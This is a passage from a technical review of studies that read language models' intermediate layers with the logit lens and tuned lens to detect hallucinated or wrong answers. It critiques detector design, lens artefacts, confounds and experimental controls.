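The SVM's input curve includes the emitted token's probability at the last layer, and Jiang and colleagues observe that wrong tokens do not reach a notably high probability there. The biggest gap in the evidence is that they report no detector trained on that last value alone, or on the curve without it. Their accuracy figures therefore cannot show whether reading the intermediate layers improves detection.

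A look inside the detector might have helped, had its type been clear. The paper calls it a linear SVM, but also says that it uses the SVC class of scikit-learn, a Python library, with default settings. According to the documentation for scikit-learn's *SVC*, the default is a radial basis function kernel, which is not linear. A linear SVM assigns one weight to each coordinate, so a reader could check whether the last layer had most of the influence. The default kernel measures how similar two curves are:

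K(x, x′) = exp(−γ · ‖x − x′‖²)

Here x and x′ are the two curves, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between them, and γ controls how quickly the similarity falls as that distance grows. The detector labels a new curve by its similarity to certain training curves, so we can't inspect a single weight for each layer. One of the paper's two descriptions must be wrong, unless the researchers changed only the kernel and kept the other default settings.

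The kernel matters more because the researchers shuffled individual curves when they split the data, so different wordings of one fact could end up on both sides. If all four wordings of a fact supplied a curve, then for any given test curve there is about a 99% chance (1 − 0.2³) that at least one of the other three was in the training set. The fact alone does not reveal the label, because every selected fact has both right and wrong replies. However, if two wordings both led the model to answer "mathematics", their curves would have the same label and may be nearly identical, so a detector that works by similarity can label one by matching it to the other.

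Templates could leak information in a similar way. If the model failed more often on "What is X's professional field? It is" than on the other wordings, a detector could do well by recognising the template from the shape of the curve. It could also do well by recognising relations, since some are harder than others, or frequently repeated answers. Testing the detector on facts, templates and relations absent from training would show how much of its accuracy remains.

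Jiang and colleagues do not report what share of their test answers was wrong, and scikit-learn's default settings do not correct for an uneven split. However, the way they selected facts limits how uneven the split can be. If a fact has four wordings, with at least one right and at least one wrong reply, between 25% and 75% of its replies are wrong. If every wording of every selected fact went into the data, a detector that always chose the more common label would be at most 75% accurate. The best result, 0.879, is well above that limit, while Pythia's tuned-lens result, 0.764, is barely above it.

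### Names against ordinary words

The Barrow example also raises the problem that right and wrong replies may begin with different kinds of words. Jiang and colleagues sorted a sample of errors by hand and grouped them by how often people had viewed the subject's Wikipedia page in the past year. They give the sample size as 200, but the counts add up to 204.

| Page views in a year | Wrong entity | Uncertain reply | Irrelevant reply |
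|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 28 | 12 | 11 |
| 10,000–100,000 | 26 | 8 | 16 |
| 100,000–1 million | 27 | 9 | 16 |
| Over 1 million | 28 | 9 | 14 |
| Total | 109 | 38 | 57 |

The mix of errors hardly changes with popularity. Only 109 of the 204 errors (53%) are wrong entities, such as Toronto instead of Ottawa. The other 95 are expressions of uncertainty or irrelevant statements, and many probably begin with an ordinary word such as "not", "a" or "the".

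Right replies in the compared pairs, by contrast, began with the first token of a city, a language, a profession or some other listed answer. A detector could therefore gain accuracy by distinguishing such words from ordinary ones, without any information about whether the answer is true. The difference is likely to show in the curves, because Gupta and colleagues found that models settle on function words at earlier layers than on content words and recalled facts. Under the tuned lens, the wrong answers in this study also settled at earlier layers than the right ones.

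A rough calculation shows how much this confound could explain. It assumes that there are 100 right and 100 wrong replies, that the wrong ones are divided as in the hand-sorted sample, and that all the uncertain or irrelevant replies, and no others, start with an ordinary word. A detector that flagged only replies starting with ordinary words would catch about 47 of the wrong replies and raise no false alarms. It would be 73% accurate, even though it couldn't tell a right answer such as Ottawa from a wrong one such as Toronto.

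Under the same assumptions, a detector that recognised ordinary words perfectly would still have to label about 84% of the remaining replies correctly to reach 87.9% overall. Accepting all of those replies as right would give only 65% accuracy on them. So word type is unlikely to explain the whole result, and something in the curves probably separates right entities from wrong ones. It could be a difference in how the model retrieves facts, but lower confidence at the last layer or overlap between training and test data would have the same effect.

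Mixing categories can inflate a detector's score, as results for another type of hallucination detector show. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tested a detector on three tasks: answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into text. For Llama-2-7B-chat, its AUROC was 0.73 on all tasks combined, but 0.64, 0.58 and 0.40 on the individual tasks. The combined score was also higher than the score on any single task for two other Llama models. This can happen when the model hallucinates more often on some tasks than others, because the detector can then improve its combined score by recognising the task. In the study of known facts, the equivalent categories would be the three kinds of reply, two of which contain only errors.

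An early rise could still be a warning sign for some wrong entities. After "was born in the city of", a model that fails to retrieve the birthplace might fall back on a frequently mentioned city such as London. A lens could predict that city from the template, much as it could predict "not" after "It is", so its early appearance would reflect a guess. This would support Jiang and colleagues' preferred interpretation, but their averages combine wrong cities with replies like the one about Barrow, so they don't show how often this happens.

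A better-controlled test would compare right and wrong entities of the same kind after the same template. Multiple-choice questions remove the difference in word type because every reply is an option letter. With such questions, Kim and colleagues found that the curves for right and wrong answers largely coincide.

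## Do other models and datasets show the same difference?

Most studies of other models and tasks do not reproduce the difference that Jiang and colleagues found. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities of right and wrong answers jump at the same layers, and studies of mathematics and of very confident answers also found little difference between them. In two studies of image descriptions, correct words appeared earlier than hallucinated ones, the reverse of what Jiang and colleagues saw under the tuned lens.

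### Multiple-choice questions

Kim and colleagues ran the most direct test. They used five open-weight models: Llama-3-8B, its instruction-tuned version, Vicuna-13B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct. The questions came from 11 multiple-choice datasets on subjects including school science, common sense, logic and reading comprehension. Each prompt asked for a single letter and ended with an open bracket, so that the next token should be the letter. The researchers dropped replies that were not an option letter, which left between 1,116 and 14,032 answers for each model on each dataset.

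They read the states with the tuned lens, using ready-made lenses for three models and training their own for the two Mistral models. For each question, they followed the letter the model output through the layers, then averaged these trajectories separately for right and wrong answers.

In all five models, the average curves for right and wrong answers rose abruptly at the same layers and then stayed above those for the other options. Wrong answers therefore showed, on average, the same late jump and lasting lead that Jiang and colleagues associate with right answers. The only consistent difference was that the curve for wrong answers was lower after the jump.

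That gap may only reflect lower final probabilities. The averages also pool all the datasets, so hard datasets contribute more to the curve for wrong answers and easy ones more to the curve for right answers. The shared jump is more informative because an average can rise steeply only if many questions jump at about the same depth, which the gradual averages in the 2024 study do not require.

Kim and colleagues also measured prediction depth, the layer at which the top option changes for the last time. Its distribution peaked at similar layers for right and wrong answers. They then calculated the correlation between prediction depth and being wrong for each model on each of 17 sets of questions. Some datasets account for more than one set because they come in several parts or with and without a supporting passage. A positive correlation means that wrong answers tend to settle later.

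According to the paper's text, 97% of these correlations are positive and 80% are below 0.300, but its table shows 81 of 85 positive (95%) and 58 below 0.300 (68%). The correlations in the table range from −0.168 to 0.484 and average 0.23. If right and wrong answers were equally common and their depths followed bell curves of equal width, a correlation of 0.23 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.63, and the highest, 0.484, to about 0.78. So wrong answers tend to settle later, but prediction depth alone would usually be a poor way to detect them.

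### Do stronger models behave differently?

Kim and colleagues looked for signs that more competent models process uncertain answers differently. They measured competence on each dataset with Cohen's kappa, which rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. They compared kappa with the gap in average prediction depth between wrong and right answers. The gap grew with kappa in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct (p < 0.05), and the trend was not quite significant in Llama-3-8B-Instruct (p = 0.06). The two largest models, Vicuna-13B and Mistral-Nemo, showed no significant trend.

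The researchers call this trend preliminary evidence that greater competence could lead to more adaptive processing. But the trend comes from comparing datasets within one model, not weaker models with stronger ones, and it is absent where an effect of model size should be clearest.

Lucky guesses could also make the gap widen as kappa rises. Suppose a model settles on answers it has learned at layer 18 and on random guesses at layer 22, and every question has four options. If it has learned 20 answers out of 100, it will guess about 20 more correctly. The right answers then settle at layer 20 on average, two layers earlier than the wrong ones. If it has learned 80, it will guess about five more correctly, and the gap widens to 3.8 layers. Kappa rises from 0.2 to 0.8 between the two cases, although learned answers still settle at layer 18 and guesses at layer 22.

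By the same arithmetic, the weak correlations may understate the difference between knowing and guessing, because some of the "right" answers are guesses. Individual curves may also contain useful information even when the average curves are similar. *LLM Microscope* (2025) reports that on MMLU, one of the datasets Kim and colleagues used, classifiers using the inner layers did better than classifiers using only the last layer.

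### How the design differs from the 2024 study

Jiang and colleagues paired two differently worded prompts about the same fact. Kim and colleagues instead kept the prompt format the same and varied the question. This removes the difference in word type between right and wrong replies, but the replies now come from different questions, which may differ in difficulty and subject.

Kim and colleagues also treat every wrong answer as a sign that the model lacks knowledge. Some of these errors may concern facts that the model could state if the question were worded differently, and they say that future tests should account for hallucinations about known facts. Their results therefore count against a general difference between right and wrong answers, but don't directly contradict a claim about hallucinations when the model knows the fact.

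Multiple choice may also hide a difference between right and wrong answers. Rana reviews earlier work that found models choose an option by its content before they connect it to its letter. If so, the jump in the letter's probability may mark that last step, which right and wrong answers share. Any difference in how the model retrieved the fact would come earlier, so a curve that tracks only the letter's probability could miss it.

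Computing probabilities over the option letters alone removes more information. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) applied the logit lens to models that judged whether news was fake by choosing between two letters, and compared probabilities over the full vocabulary with probabilities over the two letters alone. The two measures agreed closely on the study's large effects, most of which concerned the final output. In the middle layers, though, the most probable token in the full vocabulary was often an ordinary word. Probabilities over the letters alone leave out such words, so they could not reveal the early guesses that Jiang and colleagues describe, even if the models made them.

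### Wrong answers given with high confidence

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) includes only completions with a final probability of at least 0.95, so its correct and incorrect answers are nearly matched on final probability. It uses the logit lens to compare correct completions with incorrect ones that the researchers checked over at least five samples.

In every model family tested, right and wrong answers both settled at 85% of the model's depth or later, which is layers 27–31 in a 32-layer model. Before that, the probabilities were widely spread and the readings matched the final answer less than 25% of the time. The trajectories of right and wrong answers overlapped, and the paper concludes that the wrong ones gave "no early warning signal".

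This is stronger evidence against the signal than a comparison of unmatched averages, but it covers only wrong answers that a model repeats with high confidence. These are likely to include misconceptions and learned associations, which should look most like recall. Wrong tokens in the 2024 study did not reach a notably high probability at the last layer, so many of them would probably have failed the 0.95 threshold. The trajectories of these less certain errors could still differ from those of right answers, though their low final probability might already be enough to identify them.

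### Mathematics and memorised answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model by rewarding it when an automatic check finds its final answer correct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on mathematics benchmarks even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* that training with these rewards helped the model retrieve benchmark answers it had already memorised.

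The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B as controls. Given only part of a benchmark question, neither model could reliably complete it and produce the answer, so there was no sign that they had memorised the test. Under the logit lens, the probability of the answer token stayed negligible through most of both models and rose only in the last few layers, whether the output was correct or incorrect. The tracked token is presumably the one the model emitted, since it also becomes probable by the final layer when the answer is wrong.

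The Qwen model behaved differently in a case study of one question from the MATH-500 benchmark. The researchers sampled one correct reply, "4", and one wrong reply, "3". In the correct reply, the MLP block at layer 19 of 28 gave an early signal for "4". The probability of "4" dipped at layers 21 and 22, then the MLP block at layer 23 raised it strongly. In the wrong reply, the MLP blocks at layers 23–25 still favoured "4", but the signal at layer 19 was weaker and the model answered "3".

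The same early signal, dip and rise appeared on two more questions. In Qwen3-8B, a successful run had one peak, then a dip and a rise, while failed runs had several peaks. These cases fit the idea that a middle-layer signal appears when a model retrieves a stored answer and not when it has none to retrieve.

However, the evidence for this is thin because it consists of a few examples. The two replies to the MATH-500 question were separate samples, so the text before the answer may also have differed. A right answer could also appear late in Qwen2.5-Math. On another question, artificially strengthening selected neurons made the model answer correctly, but the right token appeared only in the last two layers.

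The controls are a counterexample to the idea that right answers generally emerge earlier, but their setting differs greatly from that of the 2024 study. The task was mathematics, the answers were often numbers, and Yan and colleagues analysed models that had gone through the additional training. A model may calculate a correct answer in mathematics, in which case it need not extract a fact about a subject at any layer.

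### Words in image descriptions

Vision-language models combine an image encoder with a language model, which receives the encoded image and the text prompt. They hallucinate when they describe something the image does not show. These errors contradict the input, so they may arise differently from factual errors.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding How Knowledge Evolves in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked LLaVA-1.5 to describe images in detail. They applied the model's output layer to each of its 32 layers, which is in effect a logit lens. Their main example follows 18 tokens from one description. Each token's probability was near zero in the early layers and rose sharply around layer 20. The probabilities of punctuation and easily predicted words such as "image" then stayed stable.

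In the researchers' examples, the hallucinated words "water", "ahead", "red" and "dog" overtook correct alternatives such as "camera", "behind", "black" and "sheep" in later layers. In most of these cases, the correct word was more probable after the first surge, but its probability then fell quickly as that of the hallucinated word rose. The wrong word therefore appeared late and abruptly, rather than as an early guess that the model kept.

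A second late change can't serve as a warning by itself, because in the same example description, the correct words "boy" and "standing" also changed abruptly in the later layers before the model chose them. Wang and colleagues illustrate the pattern with individual cases and do not measure how often it occurs in hallucinated and correct words.

They also describe the pattern as specific to models with image input, based on one text-only question about the first Indian to win an academic award. One question is too few to establish this. In the text-only model that Jiang and colleagues studied, which also has 32 layers, right answers appeared around layer 20, so at least the first surge seems not to depend on images.

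Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2026) compared the two kinds of word more systematically in *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation*. They used AMBER, a set of images that humans annotated with the objects present and the objects a model might invent. They tested the 7-billion-parameter versions of InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, and used the logit lens to read each model's state just before each annotated word.

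Rather than following one token, they followed a group. S_K is the set of K tokens with the highest probabilities at the last layer, and top-K mass is the total probability that an earlier layer gives to that set:

M_K(l) = Σ p_l(v), summed over every token v in S_K

Suppose K is 2 and the last layer gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 and "sheep" 0.3. If layer 20 gives "dog" 0.1 and "sheep" 0.5, then M_2(20) is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, and M_2 at the last layer is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. The measure shows how early the final candidates become probable, and it can be computed without knowing the right answer.

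Truthful words had a higher top-K mass than hallucinated ones in the middle-to-late layers, roughly 20 to 30. Their average over all layers was also higher with K set to 40. Fazli and colleagues report that the difference holds for K from 20 to 80, but the appendix they cite describes a different experiment.

Top-K mass does not show which candidate is ahead. In the example, "sheep" leads at layer 20 and "dog" leads at the output, but M_2 simply rises. The late reversals that Wang and colleagues describe could therefore leave top-K mass unchanged if both words are among the final candidates. In both studies, hallucinated words take longer to settle, but the studies measure different events.

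Both groups of words in the AMBER comparison name objects, so a difference between names and ordinary words can't explain the gap. A difference in final probability still could, because truthful words may have had higher final probabilities and the researchers did not match the groups for this. The gap could also partly reflect a word's position in the text, since Fazli and colleagues note that hallucinations are more common late in long descriptions.

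### Which answer appears early?

The table shows which kind of answer appears or settles earlier in each study.

| Study | Task | Token tracked | Lens | Earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Facts in paired wordings | Emitted | Tuned | Wrong answers |
| Jiang and colleagues | Facts in paired wordings | Emitted | Logit | Right answers |
| Kim and colleagues | Multiple choice | Emitted letter | Tuned, option letters only | Right answers, slightly |
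| *The Alignment Paradox* | Factual recall, final probability of at least 0.95 | Emitted | Logit | Neither |
| Yan and colleagues, Llama and OLMo | Mathematics | Presumably emitted | Logit | Neither |
| Yan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math | One mathematics question | Right answer in both runs | Logit | Stronger early signal in the right run |
| Wang and colleagues | Image description | Emitted and correct words | Logit | Correct words |
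| Fazli and colleagues | Image description | Final top K | Logit | Truthful words |

Wrong answers appear at earlier layers than right ones only in the tuned-lens curves of the 2024 study. In every logit-lens result, either right answers appear earlier or there is no difference. A detector that treated early appearance as a sign of error would therefore flag wrong answers in that study but right answers in several others.

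A likely cause of the reversal is the tuned lens combined with the kind of word that begins the reply. The tuned lens alone can't explain it, because Kim and colleagues also used that lens and found wrong answers settling slightly later. In early layers, the tuned lens is biased towards frequent tokens. The logit lens doesn't share this bias, and Gupta and colleagues found that most of its early predictions fall outside the 1,000 most frequent tokens. A wrong reply that begins with "not" could therefore appear early under the tuned lens and late under the logit lens, as in the 2024 study. Option letters would show no such reversal because they are compared only with one another.

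Plotting wrong names and non-answers separately in the 2024 data would test this explanation. Applying both lenses to Kim and colleagues' questions, over the full vocabulary, could provide a second test.

Final confidence might explain why the logit-lens studies have different results. The gap disappears in *The Alignment Paradox*, which selects for high final probability, but appears in the 2024 study and in the work of Fazli and colleagues, which do not. However, the mathematics controls show no gap even without this selection, and the studies also use different tasks and models. Applying the 0.95 threshold to the image descriptions would show whether truthful words still settle earlier than hallucinated ones when both have similarly high final probabilities.

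## Can the reading method itself produce the pattern?

The reading method can produce part of the pattern. The late rise of right answers in the 2024 study is probably not an artefact, because it appears at about layer 20 of 32 under both lenses. The timing of wrong answers is much less certain, since they appeared before layer 20 under the tuned lens but only in the last two layers under the logit lens. Each lens has a known weakness that could explain this difference for common words such as "not", but this is still a hypothesis.

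### When a jump is only a change of format

The logit lens applies the output matrix to intermediate states, which the model never passes to that matrix. Such a state may already contain the answer in a form the matrix does not decode. According to the documentation for the Tuned Lens software, representations may rotate, shift or stretch from layer to layer.

An invented example, which ignores normalisation, shows the effect. Suppose a state has two numbers, and the output matrix uses the first as the logit of "Paris" and its negative as the logit of "Lyon". At layer 12 the state is (0, 3), and the 3 in second place encodes that the answer is Paris. Both logits are zero, so the logit lens gives each city a probability of 0.5. At layer 20 the model moves the 3 into first place. The logits become 3 and −3, and the probability of "Paris" rises to 0.998, although the state already encoded the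 answer at layer 12. A trained correction that swapped the two numbers would have given 0.998 at layer 12.

Belrose and colleagues found such drift in Pythia-12B. They measured which coordinates of the state vary together at each layer. These patterns were less similar between layers that were farther apart, and they often changed sharply at the last layer.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also measures how far the logit lens favours some tokens over others. It compares each token's average probability under the lens, over a large sample of text, with its average at the model's output. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two sets of averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. On the same measure, the outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, although one model is 75 times the size of the other.

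The problem is worse in some model families than in others. In GPT-2, which nostalgebraist studied in the original blog post, *interpreting GPT* (2020), the readings approach the final answer fairly steadily. But when Belrose and colleagues ran a sample text through GPT-Neo-2.7B, they got no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the current input token. In such models, an answer's probability could stay near zero until the late layers whether the answer was right or wrong.

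None of these figures are for Llama-2-7B-chat, the main model in the 2024 study. The closest case is Vicuna-13B, a chat model built on LLaMA. Even a tuned lens trained on the base model matched Vicuna's output much better than the logit lens did.

Jiang and colleagues describe the logit-lens rise partly as a change of format. In their account, the model confirms a right answer and then switches at once to a "decoding mode", while a wrong answer becomes decodable much later. But a change of format alone probably doesn't explain the rise of right answers. If the logit lens had been unable to read them before layer 20, the tuned lens should have shown them earlier, and on average it did not.

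Both lenses could still miss an answer that no affine map can translate. They also read only the last position in the prompt, so they cannot show when the fact first became available elsewhere, such as at the subject's last token.

### What the tuned lens can add

The tuned lens corrects for format, but its training target, the model's final distribution, creates a different risk. A lens flexible enough to minimise the average KL divergence from that target would give

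q_l(v | h) = E[ p_L(v) | h_l = h ]

where p_L(v) is the final probability of token v, and the right-hand side is the average of that probability over all texts whose state at layer l is h. The real lens, limited to an affine map, approximates this average. At a late layer, the state usually identifies the question, so the average covers few texts. At an early layer, the state may contain little more than the last few words, and the lens then gives what usually follows those words.

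Suppose 100 prompts end in "It is" and have identical states at layer 3. In 30 of the runs, the final probability of "not" is 0.9. In the other 70 it is zero, because the model names one of many cities. The best reading at layer 3 therefore gives "not" a probability of 0.27 in all 100 runs. A plot of emitted tokens, however, tracks "not" only in the 30 runs that produced it. In the other 70 it tracks a different city each time, and each city has a very low early probability. So the wrong token, "not", seems to be present from the start and the right tokens, the cities, seem to appear later, even though the early reading is the same in every run.

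Something similar happens when Pythia-6.9B labels a text's sentiment as "positive" or "negative", a task Gupta and colleagues studied. Under the tuned lens, "positive" was on average the leading label until the last layer. A "positive" answer would therefore tend to look settled early and a "negative" answer late, regardless of which label was correct.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the lens itself makes common words dominate early readings, and concluded that it does not. In one test, they compared each token's average probability at early layers with its average at the output. The tuned lens matched the output closely, while the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability. This test is weak, because a lens that always gave the average output distribution, whatever the hidden state, would pass it. The bias measure that Belrose and colleagues used has the same weakness.

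In the other, stronger test, Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B after cutting the influence of "the" on the training loss by a factor of 1,000. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers, so the weight of common words in the lens's training loss probably doesn't explain why they dominate those layers.

Neither test shows that the model has formed a guess about a particular question. Gupta and colleagues argue that common words are a model's best guess when it has little context, but common words would also be a lens's best prediction from a state that contains little context.

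### Why the lenses disagree about wrong answers

The disagreement could be explained if many wrong replies in the 2024 study began with common words such as "not". Using the tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues found that determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at around layer 5 in both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B. Correct one-token answers to factual questions first reached it at around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama-3-8B. The logit lens underestimates common tokens in early layers, so it would tend to show the same word reaching the top rank later than the tuned lens does.

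The hypothesis may not explain every error, because more than half of the errors that Jiang and colleagues sorted by hand were wrong entities. Gupta and colleagues also used the tuned lens to track wrong answers, with Gemini 2.5 separating wrong facts, such as "New York" for the US capital, from continuations such as "the best city in the world". The first token of a multi-token name appeared in a later layer than a one-token answer when the answers were right, but not when they were wrong facts. Wrong names may therefore develop differently from right ones even without filler words, although this comparison does not show which appear earlier overall.

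A simple test would be to take the wrong token from a failed run and plot its probability at each layer in successful runs that used the same template. If "not" were equally probable at layer 5 in both kinds of run, its early probability would reflect the wording of the prompt and could not be a sign of error.

### A coding mistake at the last layer

A curve can also be wrong because of a bug, such as the double normalisation that Ruscio and Thompson corrected in their paper.

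In the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models studied, the final normalisation divides the state by its overall size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. A second pass applies the weights again, so a coordinate with a weight of 3 counts nine times as much as one with a weight of 1, instead of three times. If every weight were 1, the second pass would change nothing.

The mistake was easy to miss because the correlation between reconstructed and real logits was still at least 0.95 in every model. A high correlation does not guarantee that the reconstruction is correct. In Qwen2.5-3B the correlation was 0.956, even though the reconstructed top token matched the model's real top token only 16% of the time.

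Several conclusions changed in the revision, including one about an experiment that increases the final state's support for the right answer. The experiment raises the state's component along that token's row of the output matrix to the level typical of the model's correct answers.

| Earlier version | Revised version |
|---|---|
| Raising support for the right answer almost never changed the selected token in Qwen2.5-3B | The right first token won in 90.7% of failures |
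| Some models fail because the right answer has too little support, others because a rival has too much | Ruscio and Thompson withdrew this division and now apply a criterion to each question |
| Support for the right answer comes from late layers | Outputs from the middle layers and from late MLP blocks can both supply it, and late attention can in some models |

Ruscio and Thompson do not attribute the whole Qwen2.5-3B difference to the double normalisation, because they also changed the prompts and the selection of failures. The third conclusion changed because they now run the network with the replaced values in place, instead of adding up the contributions of separate blocks. Their earlier answer checker also counted an empty reply as correct, and correcting the checker changed the labels of 10 to 16 of the 500 questions per model.

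Double normalisation distorts only the last point in a trajectory, because the intermediate states do need normalising. The distortion could create or hide a change in the last layer, and in the 2024 study wrong answers appear under the logit lens only in the last two layers. Final-layer confidence also comes from the last point, so a detector based on it would perform worse than it should if that point were distorted. The earlier layers would then look more useful than they are.

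### What a lens decodes and what the model uses

Even an accurate reading shows only what information someone can extract from a hidden state. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the state and see how the output changes, if at all.

Activation patching tests a state's effect on the answer by copying the state from one run into another. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". When the researchers replace one of its layer-20 states with the layer-20 state at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the model answers "Paris". The logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third in the copied state, so the top token was a poor guide to the state's effect on the answer.

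Gupta and colleagues checked the timing of tuned-lens readings by patching, copying states from a sentiment task into runs on multiple-choice questions. When they patched early layers, the model still answered with an option letter, but when they patched layers beyond a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative". The tuned lens predicted the depth of this change well in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-2-7B. In Llama-3-8B it predicted the change too late, because its top tokens included "neutral" and lower-case letters, which were not valid options. A lens can therefore give the wrong depth for a token in one model even if it is accurate in others.

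Belrose and colleagues also tested the tuned lens by erasing, one at a time, the directions in a state that most affected the lens's reading, and measuring how the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the effects on the reading and on the output had a rank correlation of 0.89, and the researchers found no direction that was important to the reading but not to the output. The tuned lens thus seems to rely largely on features the model uses, at least on general text.

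Ruscio and Thompson applied a similar test to wrong answers in which the right token was decodable at an intermediate layer. Removing the direction that favoured this token lowered its final logit relative to the competing token's by 1.4 to 3.5. Removing a random direction of the same magnitude changed the difference by less than 0.1. The model apparently used the decoded evidence, but too weakly to select the right answer. Ruscio and Thompson treat these results as provisional because their code may have mixed up some repeated questions.

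The same method could test the early "not" in the 2024 study. If researchers removed the direction for "not" at layer 5 and the model still answered "not", the early reading would be a prediction produced by the lens rather than a guess the model relied on. Rana's early centroid moves almost never changed the answer, which suggests that this is possible. Jiang and colleagues set whole attention and MLP outputs to zero, so their experiment cannot isolate the effect of one token's direction.

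### Checks for a trajectory study

A study should report its curves under at least two lenses, because the choice of lens can reverse a result. Belrose and colleagues compared prediction depth with how late in training Pythia-12B had learned each question. On QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 under the tuned lens and −0.34 under the logit lens. Two methods can also produce similar totals but disagree about individual questions. When Ruscio and Thompson looked for failures in which the right answer was decodable, the logit lens and a trained correction both flagged only 36–59% of the cases that at least one of them flagged.

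Any trained reader or detector also needs a control with randomised labels. Ruscio and Thompson trained a probe to tell right answers from decoys, and it found the right answer in 27–31% of failures. A copy trained on randomly chosen "right" answers did so in 10–15%, close to the 11% expected from guessing among nine candidates.

A shuffled-label test of a detector like the SVM in the 2024 study should shuffle labels between whole groups of near-identical curves, such as those of one fact with the same reply, not between individual curves. If accuracy stayed above chance, the detector would be matching test curves to close copies in the training data.

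The last point of the curve should reproduce the model's own output. Researchers can verify this by reporting how often the two have the same top token. This rate should be close to 100%.

Finally, a prompt-only baseline would show how much a detector learns from the wording of the question. For the 2024 data, this could be a classifier that receives only the relation and the template. Jiang and colleagues report no such baseline, and trajectories can reflect the prompt. Belrose and colleagues used them to detect an added instruction to print a wrong answer, with an AUROC of 1.00 on five of nine tasks, although the instruction often also changed the answer. If the relation and template alone predicted errors with close to 88% accuracy, the detector's result would be little evidence that the curves reveal how the model recalls a fact.

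## Does the right answer appear in earlier layers when the final answer is wrong?

The right answer sometimes appears in earlier layers when the final answer is wrong, but often only weakly. In models with up to 14 billion parameters, researchers could decode it from the middle layers in roughly a quarter to two-fifths of failures, and chance probably accounts for part of that share. There is much less evidence that the right answer becomes the most probable answer in an earlier layer and that later layers then lower its probability.

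Studying this means following the gold token, the first token of the right answer, through runs that end in a wrong one. Three explanations of such errors predict different curves:

| Explanation | Gold token's trajectory in a failed run |
|---|---|
| Absent knowledge | Stays about as low as the curves of other answers of the same kind |
| Weak support | Rises above similar answers but never overtakes the emitted token |
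| Active suppression | Comes close to the top, then falls because later layers work against it |

### Decoding the right answer from failed runs

Ruscio and Thompson used PopQA, a dataset of questions about people, books and other subjects, each with a list of accepted answers. They tested eight main models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 questions each. Accuracy ranged from 13.8% to 28.0%. The researchers then repeated the experiment on five Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

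A run counts as a failure if the gold token does not have the highest final logit among content tokens (those containing a letter or digit). The gold token comes from only one of the accepted names, so a few failures may be right answers under another name. In 3–7% of the main models' failures, the answer began with the first token of a different accepted name.

For each failure, the researchers took the gold token's highest score in the layers between 40% and 90% of the model's depth. They compared it with the highest scores of up to eight decoys, which are the first tokens of other answers to the same type of question. They counted the right answer as readable if the gold token scored higher than every decoy. For a question about a birthplace, the decoys come from other people's birthplaces, so the gold token can't pass just because the middle layers encode that the answer should be a city.

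Because each method of reading a hidden state has its own bias, Ruscio and Thompson used three: the logit lens, a correction trained to predict the final state, and a probe trained to distinguish the correct token from decoys.

| Reader | Readable failures, main models | Readable failures, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23.2–41.8% | 26.8–33.4% |
| Trained correction | 33.3–42.5% | 33.6–40.7% |
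| Trained probe | 27.2–30.8% | 25.1–27.7% |
| Control probe with random labels | 10.0–14.9% | 11.5–13.5% |

In the main models, only 9.8–16.0% of failures were readable by all three methods.

A gold token counts as "readable" if it is more probable than every decoy, even if its probability is only 0.001. The token the model eventually emits could still be ahead of it at every layer. Jiang and colleagues used a stricter measure and found that the right answer ranked first at an intermediate layer in about 31% of failed runs.

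The correct answer may be readable even if the model hasn't stored the fact. Suppose a model hasn't stored a French painter's birthplace, but her name makes French cities more probable. The correct answer, "Lyon", would then beat decoys such as "Osaka" and "Toronto". A reader could also favour common answers, such as "London" for birthplaces. The control probe doesn't rule this out, because training on random labels wouldn't teach it to favour common answers. A better control would score the same gold token in runs on other questions of the same type. If "London" beat its decoys just as often when the question was about someone born elsewhere, the reader would be detecting how common the answer is.

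### How far behind is the right answer?

Ruscio and Thompson measure the right answer's final deficit with the selection margin:

M = z_gold − z_rival

Here z_gold is the gold token's logit at the last layer, and z_rival is the highest logit of any other content token. The model selects the gold token if the margin M is positive. In the invented Interpol example above, the final logits were 2 for "Lyon", the right answer, and 6 for "Paris". The margin is 2 − 6 = −4, so "Paris" is e⁴, or about 55, times as probable as "Lyon".

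A token's logit is the product of two numbers. One is the length of the token's row in the output matrix, which is fixed. The other is how far the final state extends in that row's direction, which the researchers call the token's support. In their main experiment, they moved the final state along the gold token's direction until its support reached T, the median level for right answers in the same model:

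h′ = h + (T − s) · u

Here h is the original state, s is the gold token's current support, and u is that token's row scaled to length 1.

Suppose every row in the Interpol example has length 1, so support equals the logit, and suppose T is 7. The edit raises the logit of "Lyon" from 2 to 7. It also raises the logit of "Paris" if the two rows point partly in the same direction. If the cosine between them is 0.3, "Paris" rises by 1.5, from 6 to 7.5, and stays ahead. If the cosine is 0.1, "Paris" rises by 0.5 to 6.5, and the model selects "Lyon". Ruscio and Thompson could therefore calculate in advance whether the original rival would stay ahead.

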